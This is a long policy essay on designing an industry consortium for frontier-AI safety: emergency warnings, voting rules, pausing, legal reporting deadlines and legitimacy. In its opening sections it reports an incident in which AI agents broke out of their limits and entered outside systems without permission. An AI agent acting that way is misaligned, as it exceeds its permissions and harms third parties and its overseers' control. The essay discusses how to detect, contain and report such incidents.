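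Such a rule would create a lot of work. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing old records. A first warning should therefore be short. It can state which system the agent reached, when, what is still uncertain and whom to call, and the full analysis can follow.

A consortium could also have saved some of the five days between the email and the portal's closure. It could keep a tested list of emergency contacts at national cybersecurity agencies, which know whom to alert in their own governments. Services Australia informed Australia's agency only on 15 September, and the agency contacted OpenAI the next day.

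In the Hugging Face case, the most avoidable delay was the four days between its disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. Each company already held part of the evidence. If a report of an attack by an unknown AI agent had obliged every consortium member to search its own records within 24 hours, OpenAI would probably have found the link by 17 July. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI's agents were still breaking out of their limits inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July. For this rule to work, the consortium must accept reports from non-member companies.

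Hugging Face also lost time when its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the work, so the staff switched to a model they could run themselves. OpenAI gave the company access without the restrictive filters only after the incident, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A consortium could approve emergency responders for such access in advance.

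The two weeks between the first alert and the attack are harder to blame on the lack of a consortium, because the decision to continue was OpenAI's alone. But members can hold one another to a common rule for when to stop. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, though that is an easy test, because the company already understands the incident.

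In October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, including guidance on stopping and restarting work. The practices include confirming that a problem is contained before work resumes, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem when it restarted its tests on 7 July, but an outside check of the containment might have shown that it had not.

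Members also need to know who should receive which warnings. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending reports of harm, dangerous capabilities and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts, but details of future training runs only to governments. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which discourages free riding. That condition suits routine exchanges but not urgent warnings.

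OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to review only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Their 91-page report therefore left out the decision of 27 June and the week OpenAI took to discover its role. A consortium should set the scope of such a review itself and include every decision to continue, resume or delay.

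### The cost of agreement and the cost of being overruled

Some responses, such as suspending a testing firm that all members use, need agreement among the members. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat the choice of a decision rule as a trade-off. Requiring more members to agree lengthens bargaining and makes it easier for one of them to hold out for a concession, but it also reduces how often a member suffers from a decision it opposed. The best rule minimises the combined burden of reaching agreement and of being outvoted.

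A made-up example shows how urgency changes the answer. Six members must decide on a response. Being overruled costs them $3 million in total for each member whose consent the rule does not require. Reaching agreement among k members takes k² hours, so it takes one hour for a single decision-maker and 36 hours for all six. If each hour of delay costs c million dollars, the total cost in millions is

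3(6−k) + ck².

| Members who must agree | Hours to decide | Total cost if an hour costs $0.1 million | If an hour costs $0.5 million | If an hour costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $15.1 million | $15.5 million | **$17 million** |
| 2 | 4 | $12.4 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| 3 | 9 | $9.9 million | **$13.5 million** | $27 million |
| 4 | 16 | $7.6 million | $14 million | $38 million |
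| 5 | 25 | $5.5 million | $15.5 million | $53 million |
| 6 | 36 | **$3.6 million** | $18 million | $72 million |

The members should wait for unanimity when delay does little harm, as they might for a new testing standard, but let one person decide when each hour of delay costs $2 million. A consortium that uses the same rule in both cases will be too slow in an emergency or too careless with its members' interests the rest of the time.

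Unanimity also fails more often than people expect. If each of the six members agrees with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all six agree 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and at least four agree 98% of the time. With ten members, all would agree only 35% of the time.

But members' votes are rarely independent, because many emergency decisions hurt one member much more than the rest. If the proposal is to halt one company's tests just before a launch, that company may agree with probability 0.2, while the other five, which lose nothing, may still agree with probability 0.9.

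| Rule | All six agree with probability 0.9 | One member agrees with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 53% | 12% |
| Five of six | 89% | 66% |
| Four of six | 98% | 93% |

Requiring four votes still works well in this example, but it may make a halt too easy to approve. The five rivals may support the halt because it delays a competitor, so a large majority is weak evidence that the halt is justified. An independent monitor should therefore confirm the facts before the members vote.

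Members' votes can also be correlated. If all six face the same pressure to launch, or trust the same faulty report, they may all refuse. In the extreme case where they always vote alike, with a 90% chance of voting yes, a proposal passes 90% of the time whether it needs six votes or four, so changing the threshold makes no difference.

A lower threshold saves time even when everyone agrees. If six members reply independently, at random times averaging 12 hours (an exponential distribution), the fourth reply arrives after about 11 hours on average and the sixth after about 29.

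### Coordinated pausing

The most ambitious joint decision would be to stop developing a type of model. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett set out a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
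4. The developers study the capability, put safeguards in place and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could stall at any of these steps. A developer that expects a failed test to stop its work has a reason to test less thoroughly or to call a bad result ambiguous. After a model fails, the developer must decide whether to pause only its release or also further training and internal use. Pausing only the release may leave the danger in place, but pausing all three costs the developer much more.

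The third step is the most demanding for the other companies, because their own models have not failed. A developer far behind loses little by pausing, but one about to take the lead may lose a great deal. It can argue that its work is unrelated to the failure, and its rivals may be unable to check this. An agreement to pause would also carry the antitrust risk described earlier.

The decision to resume could take the longest. If nobody knows how to make the capability safe, the pause has no clear end, and members will press for a lower threshold for resuming as their costs grow. Whoever sets that threshold decides when several companies can resume work.

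A consortium can settle some of these disputes before there is a model to argue about. It can agree on the tests and pass marks, arrange for an outside firm to run the tests, and set dates on which experts must review the evidence for continuing a pause. But it cannot make a member pause if the member would rather leave. Coordinated pausing is therefore a poor first response to an emergency, though the same tests can support a government order to pause or a developer's own decision to do so.

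### The counter-terrorism forum's protocol

Online platforms have more practice at making emergency decisions together. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an industry body whose members compete for users. In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and copies of the video spread across many platforms. The forum then created a protocol for sharing hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a copy without receiving the video.

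Its best-documented response followed the shooting in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022. The forum activated its highest alert at 4:52 p.m., more than two hours after the shooting began at about 2:30 p.m. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) explains that staff and members had been exchanging information before the activation. The alert lasted 25 hours and 39 minutes, during which members added about 870 distinct items to the database, some 740 images and 130 videos.

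The debrief does not show how many copies users saw or how quickly each platform removed them. GIFCT's public list of activations gives dates but no times, so it does not show whether the forum's response time for Buffalo was typical.

The forum replaced its alert levels in 2025. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes three current incident types. A Perpetrator Content Incident involves material that an attacker produced, such as a live stream. A Digital Footprint Incident applies when an attacker has a significant online presence but made no such material, and an Incident Advisory covers events that are still unclear. A Perpetrator Content Incident requires a formal decision by the forum's Operating Board, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*, which lists 21 activations from January to early October 2026. Seven of them were Perpetrator Content Incidents.

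Two features of the protocol would suit an AI consortium. First, information sharing starts before the board votes, so the vote does not delay the first warning. By June 2022 the forum had contacted members about more than 270 violent events but had used its highest alert only three times since adopting the protocol. Second, each company applies its own rules to the shared hashes, and an activation does not force it to delete anything. This makes agreement easier but lets a reluctant member do little.

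According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, the forum also tested its protocol with European police and governments in a six-part exercise at Europol in September 2019. It holds a debrief after every activation of its highest alert. AI developers could rehearse the Medicare case by sending a warning to a real duty officer at two in the morning and timing the reply.

### Legal deadlines for reporting

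Reporting laws set a minimum speed, but their deadlines differ. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. In November a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting California's usual 15-day limit to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

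The table applies these limits to the Medicare case, counting from 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded the break-in.

| Rule | Time allowed | Date by which a report would have been due |
|---|---|---|
| California panel's proposal | 48 hours | 14 August |
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August |
| California, ordinary deadline | 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI's actual notice | 29 days | 10 September |

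The comparison shows only how fast each rule works. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the law would probably not have covered this break-in. These laws also require reports to the state, which may not pass them to the victim in time. A consortium should therefore require its members to tell victims directly, even when no law requires it.

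The workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warn against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. Both concerns are fair, but they apply mainly to full reports. A consortium can solve most of the problem by setting two deadlines, for example 48 hours for a short warning and 15 days for an analysis that corrects it.

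Public disclosure can wait until the victim has fixed its system. OpenAI's framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A slow track can be sensible for publication, but it doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the victim.

### An officer who can act first

The cost example is a reason to let one officer decide the most urgent cases. The members can limit the officer's power by agreeing in advance on what triggers it, what the officer may order, and when the order expires.

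Triggers for a fast decision should be events that an outsider can check. Examples are an AI agent entering an outside system without permission, the confirmed theft of a model's weights, and a fault at a testing firm that several members use. "A serious threat to safety" is too vague, because members would spend the first hours arguing about its meaning.

When a trigger occurs, the officer could order all members to search and preserve their records, warn possible victims, stop using a faulty shared service, and halt the test that caused the problem. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless four of the six members voted to extend it after hearing from the independent monitor and the affected company. The officer's supporters would therefore have to find the votes, rather than the affected company.

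The officer should have no power over product launches or prices. Members are more likely to agree in advance to a narrow power, and it carries less risk under competition law.

For the order to work, each member must be able to stop the right system quickly. OpenAI needed days to find and shut down every version of its model. The developers that backed the Paris call promised to plan ways of interrupting their models but gave no timetable, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Newsom's panel wants developers to show that they can shut down a model in an emergency. A consortium could test this twice a year and deduct part of the deposit of any member that fails.

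If a member refuses the officer's order, the consortium can only apply its penalties. Newsom's panel has proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company will not contain a dangerous system. A public authority with that power would be a useful backstop for the consortium, as the federal regulator is for the American nuclear industry's own inspectors.

### False alarms and abuse of emergency powers

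An officer who acts early will often be wrong, and that can still be the right policy. Suppose a 72-hour halt costs $3 million and prevents $60 million of damage if the danger is real. The halt is worthwhile when the probability p of real danger satisfies

60p > 3,

so the officer should act on anything above a 5% chance. At 10%, nine alarms out of ten would be false. Ten halts would cost $30 million and prevent $60 million of damage on average.

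But if halting an entire company costs $300 million, the same damage can never justify it. The officer should use the narrowest measure that contains the danger, and the members should judge alarms by the evidence available at the time. This calculation also leaves out the harm done by false alarms, because staff who respond to many may take the next one less seriously. The consortium should publish the number of alarms each year and how many proved real, and retire any trigger whose alarms are almost always false.

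Deliberate misuse is a bigger danger to the consortium's survival. A member could report a rival just before a launch, or an officer who hopes to work for one developer could be harsh with another. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns similarly that state governors might use a loosely defined AI emergency to take sweeping powers. It recommends setting objective triggers and limits on scope and duration before any crisis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

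A second order on the same facts should require a vote, so that the officer cannot get around the 72-hour limit by issuing the same order again on the fourth day. The officer should give written reasons within a day, and the independent monitor should be able to cancel an order at once if the trigger was not met. The common pool should then compensate the company for its direct costs, unless the company caused the false alarm by withholding information. A member that knowingly files a false report should pay those costs itself.

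## What makes a consortium's decisions legitimate

A consortium may have the power to halt a company's tests or keep its deposit. Members accept that power when they sign the contract, but rival developers, governments and the public don't sign it. Whether they accept the consortium's power depends on who sits on its board, how it makes decisions and what those decisions achieve.

### Three sources of legitimacy

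In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons why people accept a decision they dislike. A decision has input legitimacy when the people it affects, or their representatives, had a say in it, and output legitimacy when it solves a problem they care about. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how an institution works, including whether it is open, listens to outsiders and keeps out bias and corruption.

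Scharpf and Schmidt wrote about the European Union, but their ideas also apply to a consortium. Suppose its board limits how much help a model may give to someone planning a cyberattack. The limit has input legitimacy if likely targets, such as hospitals and power companies, helped set it. It has throughput legitimacy if the board published a draft, answered criticism and barred members with a launch at stake from voting. It has output legitimacy if fewer attacks succeed afterwards.

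Results are the hardest of these to show, because serious accidents are rare and a new consortium has no record. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that new organisations of this kind solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public concern.

Schmidt argues that good results can make up for weak representation, as when an unelected central bank keeps prices stable, and that strong representation can make up for poor results. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, though trust in both can be destroyed if procedure is bad. A consortium founded by three large companies therefore can't rely on careful procedure alone. Until it has results to show, it needs to represent more people than its founders.

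### Ostrom's principles

Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed together, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that the lasting ones tended to share.

| Ostrom's principle | A possible equivalent in a safety consortium |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Published rules on who may join and what the pool contains |
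| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Dues and duties that reflect each developer's size and risk |
| Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Votes for all members, and seats for outsiders |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Monitors who answer to the whole consortium, not to the company they check |
| Penalties that start small and grow | A warning, then loss of votes and computing time, then loss of the deposit |
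| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A standing appeals panel |
| A government that accepts the users' right to organise | Legal permission for joint safety work |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | National bodies that apply international standards |

The third principle matters most for legitimacy. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they began drawing lots each September for starting places and moving along one place each day, so everybody got a turn at the good ones. They worked out the system themselves by trial and error, and they were willing to enforce it. Michael Cox and two colleagues (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found that they broadly supported Ostrom's principles.

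These fishers lose their own catch if they ruin the fishery, but much of the damage from an AI accident falls on people who have no part in building the system. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, for instance, Australian patients had the most reason to worry. A consortium could give every developer an equal vote and still leave out most of the people who bear the risk. Such a consortium would satisfy Ostrom's principle for rules about dues or computing time, which mainly affect members, but not for a rule about how dangerous a released model may be.

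### How the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority works

FINRA, which Hassabis named as his model, is a private non-profit. The National Association of Securities Dealers and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange merged to form it in 2007. US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join.

FINRA's by-laws require more public governors than industry governors on its board, and a public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Three come from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large firms, so large firms can't take all the industry seats.

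FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and demands documents from them. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm or an individual broker. Industry fees pay for this work, which costs more than $1 billion a year. That is over 300 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year.

A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, most of whose members come from outside the industry. The broker can then appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and after that to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its officers for serious failings. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, after the public has had a chance to comment.

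A scandal at NASD in the 1990s shows why the supervisor matters. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, the stock market that NASD ran. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths for 70 of the shares. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that dealers had too much influence over NASD and that NASD had failed to police them. NASD had to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

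Supervision does not guarantee good results, however. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs after an offence, 44% found another job in the industry within a year.

### What a copy without the supervisor loses

Hassabis originally wanted a body under federal oversight, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but the reviews could become compulsory. The companies later dropped federal oversight, and their planned Authority still had no legal status in late September, according to Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026).

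| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary at first | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not worked out | None announced |
| Appeal to an outside authority | The SEC, then a federal court | Not worked out | None announced |

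Without a supervisor, nobody outside the industry has to approve the rules before they take effect, and nobody can make the organisation reform itself if its members capture it. The Justice Department could still sue under competition law, as it sued 24 dealers over the Nasdaq prices. But a lawsuit comes years after the damage and doesn't let the government review a new safety standard in advance.

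A consortium that excludes a company without fair procedure also loses legal protection. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange had broken competition law by telling its members to cut their direct telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer, without a hearing or an explanation. The court ruled this way partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. A consortium that cut a rival off from a shared testing service would have no supervisor, so it would need to be especially careful to give notice, reasons and a hearing.

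Compulsory membership makes a supervisor even more important. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not, on its own, force a firm out of business when the law made membership compulsory. If Congress required AI developers to join a consortium, it would be wise to have a public agency supervise the consortium.

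### The fear of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, made the fullest case against the large developers' plans in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September. He agrees that AI needs safeguards but objects to a few dominant companies writing them while deciding how fast the technology advances. He recalls that in 1975 the SEC gave official status to three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for anyone else to qualify. The companies whose bonds they graded paid their fees. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

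The SEC did approve several other rating firms in between, but mergers brought the number back to three. A 2006 law set out how firms could qualify, and the number has since grown to about ten, though the original three still issue the great majority of ratings. Published criteria can allow competitors to enter the market, but they don't remove the advantage of being first. The example also counts against Gomez's preferred remedy, because a government agency had created the barrier.

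Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. But the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, expressed the same concern when he spoke of "moat-digging". Giving his personal opinion, he said the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He objects to combining regulation with an exemption, so his complaint has less force against a consortium that asks for no exemption and stays out of decisions about prices, output and release dates.

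The newsletter AI Central extends the argument to the White House Accord. The accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into law over time. The six signatories already have most of the safety teams and board committees it calls for, but smaller developers would have to build them. As with equal dues, a fixed cost falls hardest on a small company. Duties that cost $20 million a year would take 5% of the revenue of a developer that earns $400 million.

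Supporters reply that duties can depend on capability. Under Hassabis's proposal, start-up and university models below the frontier would be exempt, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that this avoids the accusation of holding back smaller competitors. It does so only in part, because a start-up would have to pay the full $20 million just as its model became good enough to threaten the leaders. The consortium could charge newcomers in proportion to their computing power, as suggested earlier for dues, and pay for their first audits from the pool. It should not lower the safety standard for them, because a newcomer's powerful model is as dangerous as anybody else's.

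### Leaving safety to each company

Mark Zuckerberg opposes coordination because, he says, each developer already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports his argument that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He adds that customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait. ETV Bharat attributes a similar view to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who calls AI safety an engineering problem for the companies to solve.

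These incentives are weak for harms to bystanders and harms too large for a company to pay for. The Muse delay shows that a developer can act alone when it wants to, but it is little evidence of what a reluctant developer would do. Zuckerberg does, however, support independent evaluators and wants a larger and more varied group of them, according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. A consortium could probably win Meta's support for certifying evaluators even if Meta rejected common rules on pace.

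### Open models and outside groups

Developers of open models have the most to fear from rules written without them. The Authority's first assessments would probably leave them out, and 李 describes a worry that they would also find it hard to take part in setting the standards, which could later apply to them. If a standard required every developer to be able to shut its model down everywhere, a company that runs its own model could comply, but one that has let the public download its model couldn't. Open models may really be more dangerous for this reason, and a fair process would weigh that danger against the benefits of openness with both sides present.

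Public statements from this side are mostly about why open models are valuable. For example, Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports open models because they promote competition through local control and lower costs, but it does not discuss the Authority. These developers would not be hard to consult, since the Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members when it proposed its own guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

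Outside groups object that the largest companies would decide which subjects the rules cover. Brookings, a Washington policy institute whose donors include Google and Meta, argues in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the companies would prefer purely technical standards, which give "the appearance of accountability but without substance". It wants civil society to help write standards for how the companies behave, and governments to run the process and have the power to enforce the result. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

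The companies' best reply is that government has been slow. The White House told them to agree on standards first, so waiting for a public regulator could have meant having no common standards. Government may now be moving faster. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, describes a Senate bill in preparation that would let the commerce secretary test new models before release. Government's slowness is a good reason to start a private consortium, but not to make it permanent.

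Companies also have most of the expertise. They know their models better than outsiders do, and federal testers have struggled to get money and technical staff. That is a reason to let company engineers draft and explain a standard, but it doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept, which is a question of values as well as engineering. FINRA uses industry knowledge without giving the industry a majority on its board.

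### Rules that answer the objections

Five rules would answer much of this criticism.

| Rule | Objection it meets | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published membership criteria | The founders could shut out challengers, including open-model developers | The largest members may still dominate |
| Public seats with real voting power | The companies under assessment write the rules | Public members may depend on company experts |
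| Published reasons | Safety could be a cover for commercial interests | Some evidence has to stay secret |
| Appeals that non-members can use | Excluded rivals have nowhere to turn | Without a public supervisor, a ruling binds only those who signed a contract |
| An expiry date | A private stopgap could replace public regulation | Renewal may become a formality |

Membership should be open to any developer whose models pass a published capability test and who accepts the common duties. An outside panel should decide on applications within a fixed time, such as 60 days. Developers whose models don't pass should be able to join as observers, comment on drafts and elect a representative, since they may have to follow the same rules in a year or two.

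Public seats help only if the public members can stop a decision. On a board with five frontier developers, two smaller or open-model developers and six public members, the seven developers could outvote the public members every time under a simple majority. The consortium could instead require four votes from each group, so that neither could impose a rule on the other. If every member independently supports a proposal with probability 0.9, it passes 98% of the time. If the probability is only 0.6, it passes 39% of the time, compared with 77% under a simple majority. The requirement would rarely block uncontroversial standards, but divisive ones would need more work to pass. Emergencies would still go to the officer described earlier.

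The developers should not choose the public members. National AI safety institutes, consumer organisations and likely targets such as hospitals could each appoint some, for fixed terms. The pool should pay for a small technical staff that works only for the public members, so that they don't have to rely on the companies' explanations. Hiring a respected former official to chair the board, as the Authority's founders are considering, may improve its reputation but gives the public no vote.

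Every standard should come with a published explanation that covers the evidence, the main criticisms and the votes. If the evidence would help an attacker, the board can publish a summary and let the public members see the rest. Anyone directly harmed by a decision should be able to appeal it, including a developer that the consortium refused to admit or a testing firm that lost its certification. The appeals panel needs members who have no ties to any developer.

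Gomez's other historical example is useful for designing an expiry date. In 1985 the European Commission exempted carmakers' dealer agreements from competition law, which gave manufacturers control over who could sell and service their cars. The exemption was due to end after ten years, but the Commission renewed it, and a new version loosened manufacturers' control over repairs only in 2002. Officials had to review the arrangement because it had an expiry date, but substantial change took 17 years. A consortium's power to set standards should therefore lapse after about three years unless a public body, rather than the consortium's own members, renews it. Its warning service and emergency team should continue either way.

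None of these rules addresses Zuckerberg's objection, because he doubts the need for coordination itself. The consortium can partly address it by limiting itself to work that a company can't do well alone, such as certifying evaluators and passing on urgent warnings.

### The limits of a body from one country

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, and a body they created would affect people everywhere. Hassabis's proposal covers models from any country, whether open or closed. If the United States made such reviews compulsory, a Chinese or French developer might have to submit its model to an organisation where it had no vote. An American body would also have little control over a foreign model that people can download.

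In *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026), Gomez argues that the public and governments should find the solutions, in consultation with industry, and that countries should coordinate them globally. Hassabis sees an American body as a first step towards international agreement. The two positions are compatible if other countries can still change the rules when they join. But the American companies will resist changing a standard they have already built their products around.

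Brookings points to two models from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted. The Basel Committee, which central banks founded in 1974, writes rules for how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Both show that an international standard can have force without a world regulator. But more than 200 countries and territories have committed to the task force's standards, and it has only about 40 members, so most of them have no direct vote on the rules they follow.

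Governments also disagree about how to supervise AI. After the Paris meeting in November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported. A consortium can respect these differences by sharing test methods and warnings internationally while each country decides which models to allow. It could start by giving foreign safety institutes some of its public seats and by treating victims abroad the same as victims at home, for example by giving a hospital in Nairobi the same 48-hour warning as one in New York.
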